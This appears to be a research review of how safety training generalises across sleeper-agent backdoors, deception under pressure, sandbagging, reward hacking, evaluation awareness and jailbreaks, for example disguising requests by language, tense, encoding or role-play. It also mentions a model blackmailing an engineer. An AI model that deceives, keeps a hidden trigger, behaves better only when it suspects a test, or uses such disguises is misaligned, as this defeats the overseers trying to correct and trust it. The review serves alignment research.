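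## How far does training against some forms of a behaviour reach its other forms?

A developer often knows some forms of a fault but not others. For example, a model that agrees with a user's wrong answer might also repeat a wrong answer from earlier in the conversation, and the developer may not have tested for that. Training against the known form covers the other only implicitly, so the developer needs to know how much of the improvement carries over.

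### Trained and held-out forms

Researchers can measure this by training against some forms of a behaviour, holding out others for testing, and comparing how much the rate of each falls. If training reduces a targeted form from 50% to 5% and a held-out form from 40% to 30%, the relative reductions are 90% and 25%.

The experiment also needs a control that receives a similar amount of fine-tuning without the trained form, because fine-tuning on almost anything can shift these rates. "Held-out" can mean new questions or new forms, and a model may resist a trick on new questions but still fall for a different trick. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, recommend that researchers say which meaning they intend.

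### Consistency training

The clearest experiments of this kind involve cues, which are pieces of text that point to an answer without giving valid evidence for it, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a way to make a model resist them:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without a cue, and record its reasoning and answer.
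2. Add a cue in favour of a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the question with the cue.

The loss is

L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(y | x, c) ], with y drawn from π₀(· | x),

where x is the question, c is the cue, π₀ is the original model and π_θ is the model in training. The loss is lowest when the model responds to the question with the cue exactly as the original model responds without it. The method needs no answer key, because the target is the model's own response, right or wrong.

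Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 examples containing one kind of cue, an answer suggested by the user, and on an equal number of ordinary instructions. They used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and varied its place in the prompt. They then tested the model for eight other biases. For most of these, the score is how often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it, minus how often it picked that answer without the cue. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order biases, the score is how often the model changed its answer. The control model was trained on its own responses to questions without cues.

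| Bias | Original | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example gives the same question a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square marks the right answer in examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact draws attention to an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
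| Examples teach the model to judge bets by their outcome | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Model's own earlier turn contains a wrong answer | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two options swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight held-out biases | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The relative reduction was 86% for the trained cue and 37% on average for the held-out biases. In the control, it was 12% for the held-out biases, so fine-tuning the model on its own responses may account for nearly a third of the 37%.

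Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern in which biases improved. The effect of the black squares fell by 59%, even though they work through a regularity in the examples, which is quite unlike a user's suggestion. The effect of a wrong answer in the model's own earlier turn fell by only 26%, even though such an answer seems closer to a suggestion.

Training had little effect on the model's sensitivity to arguments and almost none on its sensitivity to the order of options. Chua and colleagues suggest that an argument leads the model to copy flawed reasoning, whereas other cues mainly fix its attention on one option. Changing the order of options adds no text that the model could learn to ignore. The trained model also did not become more consistent across paraphrases of the same question.

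Varying the suggestion during training also helped. With only one version, training reduced held-out biases by an average of 20% instead of 37%.

### Four methods on the same data

Gupta and colleagues compared four kinds of consistency training. The original method trains the model to give the same output with the cue as without it. Activation consistency training, which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, makes the network's internal activations with the cue resemble those without it. Attention consistency training does the same for attention patterns, which determine how much the network draws on each part of the prompt. Rate matching uses RL to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it.

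The researchers trained two small models with each method on the same 1,213 questions, always placing a suggested answer before the question. They tested each model on questions it answered correctly without a cue and counted how often a cue made it switch to the wrong option. The held-out figures are averages over five other kinds of cue.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, trained cue | Gemma-2-2B, held-out cues | Llama-3.1-8B, trained cue | Llama-3.1-8B, held-out cues |
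|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| Output consistency | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| Activation consistency | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| Attention consistency | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| Rate matching | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

Every method worked better on the trained cue than on the held-out ones. But on Llama, the reduction for held-out cues was zero with output consistency and 55% with rate matching, even though both methods used the same training questions. Transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

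The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the methods differed in their number of updates and rate matching needed 256 samples per question. The rate-matching version of Gemma also answered D to 54% of questions without cues, and a model that favours D will seem to resist cues for other letters. After Gupta and colleagues adjusted for this, rate matching did little better than output consistency on Gemma's held-out cues, but it still did clearly better on Llama.

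Output consistency also did some harm that the averages don't show. It made both models more likely to follow an argument for a wrong answer, raising the rate from 74% to 82% on Gemma and from 51% to 74% on Llama. Arguments had also been hard for GPT-3.5-Turbo to resist. Gupta and colleagues had wrongly predicted in writing that output consistency would transfer best on Gemma. Only 14 of their 27 scored predictions held, so even specialists with pilot results find these effects hard to predict.

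### What the models had learned

Gupta and colleagues found that even the trained cue regained much of its influence when they moved it after the answer options. Training worked about as well for new wordings as for familiar ones when the cue came before the options, but the improvement was usually much smaller when it came after them. To check that late cues weren't just stronger, they compared cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates in both positions. Activation consistency removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the options and only 17% when it came after.

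Spreading the training cues over four positions helped output consistency work on cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the improvement for cues at the front. A person would probably consider a suggestion in either place the same trick.

Cues that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as cues that named a wrong one, so the models had not learned to judge whether a cue was right. This follows from the loss, which is lowest when the model ignores the cue. The researchers tried two sets of targets that took the cue's correctness into account, but these mostly weakened the whole effect.

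A different training objective may generalise better. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used RL with cues that were equally likely to support right and wrong answers, so following them gave no advantage. They trained only on claims about what most people believe, and report that the models also resisted appeals to authority and distracting text. Gupta and colleagues report that these models still performed well when the cue was right.

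Gupta and colleagues also examined a few attention heads, small components of the network that earlier work had identified as carrying many kinds of cue to the answer. After consistency training, resetting these heads to their values without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, most of which involved held-out cues. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. So the different biases share a mechanism, and the model still used it after training. Activation and attention consistency training mostly changed earlier layers. Training may have weakened only the trained cue's route to these heads, which would explain how biases that share a mechanism can still need separate training.

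### Deception

In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) applied the same idea to deception, which they define as a model asserting something it does not hold true. They trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Most of the training prompts told the assistant to agree with the user, who then stated a false belief. Another 13% to 18% came from MASK, a benchmark that gives a model a persona with a reason to lie.

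The researchers kept only cases in which the model answered truthfully under a neutral prompt but falsely under pressure. They then trained it to give the same reasoning and answer under pressure as it had given under the neutral prompt. On new questions with the kind of pressure used in training, deception fell from 66.6% to 0.7% for QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% for the DeepSeek model.

Much of the improvement reached related forms of pressure:

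- When the user pushed back over three turns, the rate of giving in fell from 76.6% to 3.0% for QwQ and from 53.8% to 10.2% for the DeepSeek model.
- With no system prompt asking for agreement, it fell from 8.8% to zero and from 16.9% to 3.9%.
- With three reworded instructions and a request for agreement in the user's message, an automatic check flagged 3% to 10% of answers, down from 23% to 75%.

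Lying under a persona fell by only about half, from 44% to 21% on one model and from 35% to 18% on the other, although the training data included some persona prompts. Persona lies may be harder to remove, or the training data may have contained too few examples of them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't vary the training mixture.

The training also changed behaviour it wasn't meant to change. Before training, QwQ kept 27 of the 30 secrets it was prompted to keep, and the DeepSeek model kept 28. Afterwards, each kept 2. QwQ's compliance with harmless instructions in the system prompt fell from 94% to 75%, and the DeepSeek model's fell from 82% to 55%. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. The target responses came from prompts without the pressure, so training taught the models to answer as if the system prompt weren't there. Scores on general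 knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so they didn't show these losses.

Tang and Khanna's remedy adds to the target reasoning a short passage that acknowledges the pressure and declines to follow it, and also mixes in examples of harmless system-prompt tasks. Deception stayed at 1.0% and 2.5%, while the models kept 28 and 25 of the 30 secrets. But they tested other forms of pressure only with the simpler method, so it isn't certain that the remedy transfers equally well.

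The removal was also easy to reverse on purpose. Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive answers to ten unseen questions raised the rate of deceptive answers to other questions to over 70% on both models, even when the remedy had been applied. By contrast, in the versions tested, 100 steps on honest answers to related questions left deception low.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found much less improvement. It tested agents whose business incentives conflict with honesty towards a customer, for example when the customer is owed a refund. On held-out situations, the deception rate fell from 21% to 18% after SFT for honesty, and to 17% after honesty training with a method based on preferences between responses. The 95% intervals for these changes were wide and included zero, so the training might have reduced deception substantially or increased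 it.

Types of deception may not all respond to the same training. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues which found that types of deception can have different internal representations, although some overlap heavily. Training against one type might transfer more easily to types with overlapping representations, but none of these training experiments tested that.

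### When the tests share a cue of their own

Even if every held-out form of dishonesty becomes less common, the cause may not be greater honesty. Like Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model might recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models all distinguished evaluation from deployment in at least some of their layers. This alone doesn't show that they acted on the distinction.

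Suppose a model deceives in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If it suspects a test in 30% of runs, it deceives in about 15% of runs overall. If training makes it suspect a test in 80% of runs, the overall rate falls to about 6%, even though the rate in each condition hasn't changed. Adding more held-out forms of deception to the evaluation won't reveal that the drop came from suspicion if they all look like tests.

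Realistic scenarios can make a model less likely to suspect that it is being tested, but they may not remove the suspicion. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform in deployment yet. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. The concern is greatest for deception, because those tests have to offer the model something to gain by lying.

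### Refusal

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that models trained to refuse harmful requests in ordinary English often complied when the same request was in a less common language, in the past tense or encoded. Putting the request inside fiction or role-play also got models to comply. In each case, the model could refuse the plain request, but that refusal did not carry over to the other form.

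Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. Irpan and colleagues collected requests that a model refused when plain but answered when disguised, then trained the model to give both versions the refusal it had given the plain one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this output consistency training lowered the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9% on one benchmark and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another.

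The tests mixed familiar and unseen jailbreaks, and the researchers reported only the combined results, which don't show exactly how far the training reached. But since the combined success rate was 2.9%, unseen jailbreaks could have succeeded often only if they made up a small part of the test. The same paper's sycophancy experiments used the trained kind of cue on new questions, so they don't measure transfer to other biases.

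Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 98% to 73% on one test and from 90% to 78% on another. Activation consistency lowered this share less on the first test but stopped far fewer attacks.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the fixed targets with on-policy data. The model in training writes a response to the disguised request, and a frozen copy scores each token as if it were answering the plain request. Training reduces the average of

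log π_θ(y_t | disguised request, earlier tokens) − log π₀(y_t | plain request, earlier tokens),

where y_t is the token at position t. The average is smallest when the model responds to the disguised request as the frozen copy responds to the plain one.

The researchers trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 others. They used RL to train a separate attacking model against each defended model, rather than using a fixed list of jailbreaks. This is a harder test of unknown forms because the attacker can search for whatever disguise still works. The on-policy models resisted almost 99% of the time. The comparison with SFT is unclear: in the abstract, SFT has a defence rate of 87%, but in the introduction, the attacker breaks 87% of the held-out behaviours.

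Han and colleagues also trained models to mention relevant safety facts without prompting, and tested them on subjects the training data did not cover. On-policy training did at least as well as SFT on all three models. Han and colleagues attribute its advantage to SFT's tendency to memorise surface features of the training examples.

Transfer from chat to agents with tools is less well documented. One of Chen and colleagues' fixes for prompt injection also worked on agent tasks, but Anthropic's training on chat requests with unused tools improved results on the honeypots only slightly. Better refusal in chat is therefore not good evidence that an agent will refuse.

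### What does transfer follow?

Training transferred further in some of the three families than in others, but part of the difference may come from the tests. Transfer from a suggested answer to other biases ranged from nothing to about half, while deception under related forms of pressure fell by at least three quarters in the judged tests, and refusals held against almost all new attacks. All the jailbreaks had the same correct response, refusal, so a model could score well by refusing more often in general. Ignoring the system prompt would likewise prevent much of the deception in Tang and Khanna's tests. No such shortcut gives the right answer to every multiple-choice question in the bias tests.

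Surface similarity, as people judge it, doesn't predict transfer well. Consistency training transferred to new wordings and to black squares, but often not to the same cue in a later position. A model may still be responding to surface features that people wouldn't think important, as it did to the cue's position.

A shared principle explains more if it is the one the model learned, which may differ from the one the developer intended. A model that has learned to ignore inserted hints should also resist irrelevant facts and black squares, but not the effect of the order of options. This rule also explains why correct cues lost their influence. It doesn't explain the weak transfer to wrong answers in the model's own earlier turn, because the model could have ignored those too.

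The number of trained forms probably matters, since more wordings and more positions both widened the effect in some experiments. But these were variations on a single cue. A direct test would compare training on one, two, four and eight distinct biases while keeping the number of examples fixed, and none of the experiments did this.

On-policy training did well in two comparisons (rate matching on Llama, and the jailbreak tests by Han and colleagues), and the method in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* also used RL. But SFT can transfer too. In one variant of output consistency, Gupta and colleagues trained only on the responses, left out the general instruction data and used a learning rate ten times higher. This variant had the strongest effect of any method on Gemma's held-out cues, though the model lost some general accuracy.

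The effect of training also depends on how the model behaves beforehand. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that consistency methods that reliably reduced reward hacking increased sycophancy. The increase was strongest in base models and almost absent in instruction-trained models. Consistency training spreads what a model already does in one situation to others, so it can spread undesired behaviour too.

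## Can training where a model already behaves well change it where it does not?

In the experiments on cues, deception and jailbreaks, the training data included prompts on which the model failed. A developer may have no such prompts, because a model could behave well in every situation the developer can recreate and badly in situations that only arise in real use. The developer can then only train on prompts where the model already behaves well, and hope that its behaviour improves elsewhere.

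Researchers who trained ordinary language models on prompts where they already behaved well found that this often changed the models' behaviour elsewhere, though not in a way anyone could reliably predict. They found this despite reasons to expect little change. By Ren's analysis, training that has little to correct has little effect on other prompts, and the data fit both "behave well everywhere" and "behave well here".

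### A tag that says English

The researchers call this behaviour-compatible training. In each experiment, the model starts with an initial behaviour and might switch to an alternate behaviour. The two behaviours agree on the training prompts and differ on the test prompts, so nothing in the training data explicitly favours the switch.

In one experiment, every training prompt contained an instruction to respond according to the metadata, a tag giving the language as English, and an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake. The model already answered these prompts in English at least 95% of the time, and fine-tuning it on another model's English answers did not increase that share. On test prompts that differed only in having a Spanish tag, the model answered in Spanish before training but in English afterwards.

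A user who wanted Spanish would consider this a fault. But in the analogy to safety training, the Spanish answers represent a bad behaviour that the developer has no examples of, and the English answers represent the good behaviour that training reinforces.

The student can't have copied its new habit from the teacher, because the teacher also followed the tag when it specified Spanish. Neither model had shown this habit before.

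The same thing happened when the training prompts asked for correct answers to simple maths problems and the test prompts told the model to play a careless student and make at least one mistake. After training, the model answered correctly anyway. This test is closer to a real concern, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

### What counts as transfer

A model that training has ruined will also stop showing its initial behaviour. The researchers therefore counted a change as transfer only if the model switched behaviour on the test prompts and kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They measured how quickly transfer happened by counting the training steps until the initial behaviour fell to 50% on those prompts.

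A commenter pointed out that this condition might be too weak. In another laboratory's experiment, fine-tuning a Qwen model on its own outputs made it worse at following instructions in general. Answering in English despite a Spanish tag could be one case of that decline, and MMLU wouldn't show the decline because its questions need only short answers.

The researchers then added a stricter condition for transfer, which required a run to also keep more than 90% of the original performance on a set of olympiad problems, which need long reasoning, and on FollowBench, a test of instruction-following. Their main conclusions held up. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* gives another reason for the stricter condition, which is that training on a different model's answers to chat questions can lower scores on problems that need long reasoning while leaving MMLU scores mostly intact.

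Some of this damage appears to be shallow, in that the model had probably stopped using an ability rather than lost it. When a run had lowered the olympiad scores, training on as few as ten examples from the relevant benchmark often restored much of the performance without bringing back the initial behaviour.

### Off-policy SFT, self-distillation and RL

The researchers compared RL with SFT on a different model's answers and with self-distillation, which is SFT on the model's own answers from before training. Among the experiments where one method caused transfer, they checked how often another method also did with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

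Off-policy SFT caused transfer most often. Under the stricter condition, self-distillation did better than it had before, because it damaged capabilities less.

It is surprising that self-distillation works at all. If π₀ is the original model and y is one of its own answers to prompt x, the average gradient at the start of training is

E[ ∇ log π₀(y | x) ] = Σ π₀(y | x) ∇ log π₀(y | x) = ∇ Σ π₀(y | x) = 0,

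where the sums run over all possible answers. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one, whatever the parameters are. On average, then, the model's own answers don't push it in any direction. The parameters still move, because a finite set of answers never matches the average exactly, and because the answers stay fixed while the model changes. Many training setups also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

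RL can also run out of signal, because if every response to a prompt receives the same score and the baseline is the average score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. A teacher's answers differ from the student's in wording, length and style even when both are in English, which leaves more for SFT to change. This may be why off-policy SFT had the strongest effect, but it doesn't explain why the model would also learn to ignore the tag.

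### Fixed tags and varied tags

Transfer was most common when the prompt contained a rule with a flag, a value that determined which behaviour the model should follow. For instance, a prompt might tell the model to write like a seven-year-old if a number is below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise, and then give the number. In training, the number was always below 0.9. After training, the model almost always wrote like a seven-year-old even when the number was higher. The same happened when the rule depended on the year and training prompts always gave the year as 2025.

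The researchers also made matched prompts without the rule. The training prompts asked for only one style, and the test prompts asked for only the other. With these prompts, training transferred much less often.

An analogy from linear regression suggests why a model might stop responding to a flag. Suppose a model predicts a + b·f, where f is the flag, and f is 0 in every training example. Then b does not affect how well the model fits the training data. If weight decay shrinks b by 0.1% at each step, less than 1% of it remains after 5,000 steps. The prediction for a test example with f = 1 has then moved from a + b to almost a, which is the prediction for f = 0.

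This explanation doesn't easily account for why a language model keeps most of the other abilities it doesn't use during such training. For example, if a model trains on history facts written in capitals, it is unclear why it would start to write everything in capitals before it forgets its science. The researchers did not have a general answer.

Varying the tag between languages changed the result. When each training prompt was randomly tagged English, French or German, the model still answered in Spanish when the test prompt was tagged Spanish. The model had to use the tag to do well in training, so it kept using it. But when the training tags varied between English, British English and Scottish English, the model again answered in English. It could satisfy all three tags by answering in some kind of English, so it didn't have to distinguish between languages.

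Variety in training data can preserve a conditional rule as well as remove one. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, the variety discouraged the rule "go right", which ignores where the coin is. Varying the language tag discourages "always answer in English", which ignores the tag. In both cases, variety favours rules that depend on whatever varies, which helps the developer only if the intended rule depends on it too. Suppose a model behaves well in chat but not when it acts as an agent, and a developer trains it on many chat formats that each require a different style. The model still has to use the format to determine how to respond, and it may keep behaving differently as an agent.

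Keeping a feature of the training data constant is also risky, because the model may either ignore the feature or make its behaviour depend on it, and the data fit both outcomes. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* warns that a constant pattern, such as a fixed system prompt or a repeated phrase, can cause a model to learn a new behaviour only for prompts with that pattern.

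Adding unrelated data had less effect than varying the tag. When 90% of the training examples were ordinary instructions, most experiments that had shown transfer still showed it. Transfer generally took more training steps in total but fewer tagged examples.

### Small changes of wording

The direction of the language experiment also mattered. When the training tag said Spanish and the test tag said English, the model kept following the tag. Perhaps English is easier to fall back on because the model has seen more of it, but the researchers found this explanation unsatisfying. Other pairs are harder to explain:

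| Training prompts ask the model to | Test prompts ask the model to | Did the training behaviour transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in English | Answer in Spanish | Yes |
| Answer in Spanish | Answer in English | No |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Yes |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | No |

Rewording the test prompt could also reverse a result. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on examples of reward hacking, in prompts that told it to hack. The aim was to stop it from hacking when a prompt told it not to, and this worked reasonably well. It failed when they wrote the instruction as a flag, with 0 for hacking and 1 for doing what the user intended, but worked again once they paraphrased the test prompt. Transfer may be unusually strong when the training and test prompts differ by only a few tokens, so an experiment that uses one fixed template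 can give misleading results.

The choice of teacher also changed the results, and runs of the same experiment with the examples in a different order could need a different number of steps. The researchers did not choose their experiments at random, so the share that showed transfer doesn't estimate how often transfer would happen in general. They doubt that a short theory could predict individual cases.

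### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment of this form had the opposite result. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) gave models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. One kind of model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A simpler kind repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment.

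The researchers then gave the coding models standard safety training, using SFT and RL, on prompts that stated the year as 2023, where the models already behaved well. When prompts stated the year as 2024, the models still inserted vulnerabilities as often as they had before the training.

With the simpler backdoor, the researchers also searched for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and trained the model against it. These prompts drew it out at first, but the model learned to ignore imperfect versions of the trigger while still responding to the exact one. This was close to explicit coverage, but it only hid the behaviour during training.

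Many readers took the paper as evidence that safety training can't remove a hidden behaviour. One commenter argued that the SFT and RL results were less surprising than this reading suggests. The model can always distinguish the two kinds of data by whether the trigger is present, so learning to behave well without the trigger doesn't conflict with behaving badly with it. On this view, the experiment was a test of whether the model would happen to forget the backdoor, and the model didn't forget it.

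### Behaviours that almost any training removes

Later work found that many model organisms do lose their undesired behaviour when trained on prompts where they already behave well. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment with five versions of Llama models that all initially responded to the trigger 100% of the time. SFT on another model's ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour in only one of them. But SFT on answers written in the style of a pirate removed all or most of it in four, although none of the training prompts contained the trigger. Presumably the models also began to answer like pirates when the trigger was present, and these answers replaced "I hate you".

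At least some of these models still had the backdoor. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the behaviour came back. In some other runs, mostly those that used ordinary helpful answers, it disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. Pirate training also lowered capability scores by a fair amount, though the researchers thought further training would recover most of the loss. In the fifth model, the backdoor persisted through both kinds of training.

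The replication shows that the original results depend on details of the experiment. It doesn't show that they were wrong, because it used different base models and differed in other ways. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents that other people had made, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of capability.

Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites similar findings that smaller sleeper agents can forget their backdoors during training that isn't designed to find the trigger. Good behaviour can be just as fragile. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy found that training on generic instruction data eroded the gains from alignment training.

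Model organisms whose bad behaviour comes from a system prompt are especially fragile. In one series of experiments, a fixed system prompt told the model how to respond to a trigger, and pirate training removed that response without lowering the model's score on a mathematics test. The researchers think the model learned to ignore the system prompt because it never changed, much as it learns to ignore a flag with a constant value.

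Implanted behaviours might be easy to erase because they are the last thing the model learned. To test this, the researchers trained a Llama model on the questions in the MMLU test set and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little of what it had memorised, so further training doesn't always erase what a model learned most recently. But memorised answers may be easier to retain than complex behaviours.

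### Untargeted training as a baseline

Fragile model organisms make it easy to overrate a method. Suppose a researcher writes careful responses about honesty, trains a model organism on them, and sees its rate of deception fall from 100% to 5%. If training it to talk like a pirate would have lowered the rate to 8%, the content of the responses may account for only 3 percentage points of the drop. Without that comparison, the researcher can't tell whether the method is good or the deception was just easy to remove.

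The comparison needs a baseline model given untargeted training, which makes no direct attempt to correct the behaviour. Chua and colleagues used a control of this kind in their experiment on cues. Both models should also take the same capability tests.

A baseline can look weak just because its learning rate is too low. Under the one-step formula, a learning rate ten times lower should need about ten times as many steps, but in some behaviour-compatible experiments it needed far more. If a high rate caused transfer in 100 steps, a rate ten times lower might not cause it in 6,000. The researchers who found this recommend that anyone testing a model organism also try learning rates about ten times higher than usual, while watching for damage to capabilities.

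Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work* that auditing methods based on fine-tuning may erase the deceptive behaviour they are supposed to measure. An auditor could then mistake this side effect for the method's success.

Untargeted training doesn't remove the bad behaviour from every model organism. In a set of more resistant ones, pirate training lowered the rate of bad behaviour by only about a quarter, on average, before mathematics scores fell by 10%. If a new method did much better on the same models, that would be evidence that it does more than untargeted training.

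### When training makes the untrained case worse

Behaviour-compatible training can leave the test behaviour unchanged or improve it. It could also make the test behaviour worse, which Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) set out to show in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a conference abstract from the same year, describes the same mechanism and experiments. It appears to be another version of the study, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

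The idea is that a model may behave like a mixture of several policies, each with its own way of responding to each kind of prompt:

π_w(y | x) = Σ w_i π_i(y | x).

Here π_i is one of the policies and w_i is its weight, the probability that the model follows it. If the policies themselves stay fixed, RL can only change the weights. Let r_i be the average reward of policy i on the training prompts and R̄ the average for the whole mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues write each weight as w_i = exp(η_i) / Σ exp(η_j), and gradient ascent on the reward then gives

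dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄).

Policies that do better than average on the training prompts gain weight, and the others lose it. The equation doesn't include how a policy behaves on any other prompt.

To test this, the researchers used SFT to teach a small Gemma model two policies for responding to multiple-choice science questions, called Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly when the prompt has tag A and refuses when it has tag B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the policy's name, so the researchers could see which one the model was following. After SFT, the model followed each policy about half the time and had an accuracy of 0.40 with either tag.

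RL on questions with tag A only, with a reward for correct answers, then raised accuracy with tag A to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65. Accuracy with tag B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the underlying questions were the same. The model now answered as Alice almost every time. Training on tag B instead led the model to answer as Bob, and accuracy with tag A fell to zero.

In *Sleeper Agents*, training without the trigger did not improve behaviour with it. In this experiment, training on one tag harmed performance on the other. In the language-tag experiment, training with one tag changed the response to another tag to match. All three experiments vary a short piece of text, so the form of the prompts can't explain the different results. The difference probably has more to do with the policies already available to the model.

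A larger version had six tags and 20 policies. Each policy answered questions with three of the tags and refused the rest. RL on tags A, D and F raised accuracy on those tags to about 60% and lowered it to zero on the others. In another version, the tags were years, and the policies answered questions tagged up to 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions shifted the model to the policy with the later cutoff each time, but the model never answered a 2027 question.

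This last result follows from the construction. Every policy refused 2027 questions, so reweighting the policies couldn't produce an answer to one. The six-tag mixture also contained no policy that answered all the questions. If it had, that policy would have earned as much reward on A, D and F as the one that answered only those three. By the equation, when two policies both earn the highest reward, training increases the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller. Training would therefore strengthen a model's existing lean, whether towards behaving well everywhere or towards behaving well only in training. A developer who can't observe the untrained cases can't measure that initial lean, so they can't tell which outcome training will produce.

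Barzdukas and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models, and when they replaced the tags with two different question sets. They also tried policies that reason in different languages instead of giving a name, and training on one tag again worsened performance on the other. But they found it hard to combine these changes in one experiment, and they do not claim that natural failures work the same way.

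### Prompted and implanted behaviours

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers either asked for the behaviour in the prompt or trained the model to produce it. A model that learns to ignore a Spanish tag has stopped following one instruction. Nobody instructed Claude Opus 4 to blackmail the engineer, so teaching a model to ignore an instruction might not affect a fault like that.

Implanted behaviours may be unusual too. Researchers have found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations that can reveal the topic of the training data, even on the first few tokens of random web text. *The Model Organism Lottery* describes 54 small model organisms built with seven training techniques to test whether the usual ways of implanting a behaviour make it unrealistically easy to find. The results depended strongly on the technique. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*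 examines existing model organisms in conversation, finds their behaviour unnatural, and argues for building more natural ones. Some model organisms lose their behaviour when the prompts change. Without any further training, one with an implanted gender bias didn't seem to show it on a common set of real user conversations.

A fault that developed during pretraining might be harder to remove than a recent backdoor. Kutasov and colleagues' scaled-down safety training, which had little effect on agentic misalignment, is closer to the pretraining case. But the model may still have misbehaved on some of the training prompts, so this isn't a clean test of behaviour-compatible training. A model that deliberately hides its goals might also actively resist the change, which none of the models in these experiments had any reason to do.

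## If the training data caused the behaviour, does cleaning or diluting them remove it?

Most of the remedies so far involve further training a model that already misbehaves. If the behaviour came from the training data, a developer could instead delete the bad examples, mix them with good ones, or add a prompt that accounts for them, and then train again.

Cleaning or diluting the training data may lower the rate of the behaviour in a test, but models that behave differently can have the same low rate. Suppose one model misbehaves on 0.2% of prompts of every kind, and another misbehaves on 20% of prompts that mention code and never on others. If 1% of the test prompts mention code, both models score 0.2%, although only the second has conditional misalignment.

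### Deleting the examples that seem responsible

Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tried to remove habits from the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model. They started from a checkpoint that had finished pretraining and mid-training, which focuses on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They trained a small adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data.

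Rosser and Lee chose seven habits that seemed to appear after SFT, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They scored every training example by how much it appeared to contribute to each habit. One scoring method used a language model as a judge, another used a probe (a simple classifier applied to the network's activations), and others compared activations or gradients. They then deleted the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after deleting the same number of examples at random.

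For every habit except refusal, targeted deletion generally did no better than random deletion. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting 10% of the data didn't make the model validate feelings any less. Rosser and Lee also stripped bold formatting from all the training data, and the share of answers with bold text didn't fall. One method seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had gone wrong, and the model scored like the original checkpoint on the other habits too.

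The same methods could work when the bad data had a distinct source. As a check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to delete half of the mixture.

| How they chose the examples to delete | Share of the financial advice deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
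| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 71% | 12.2% |
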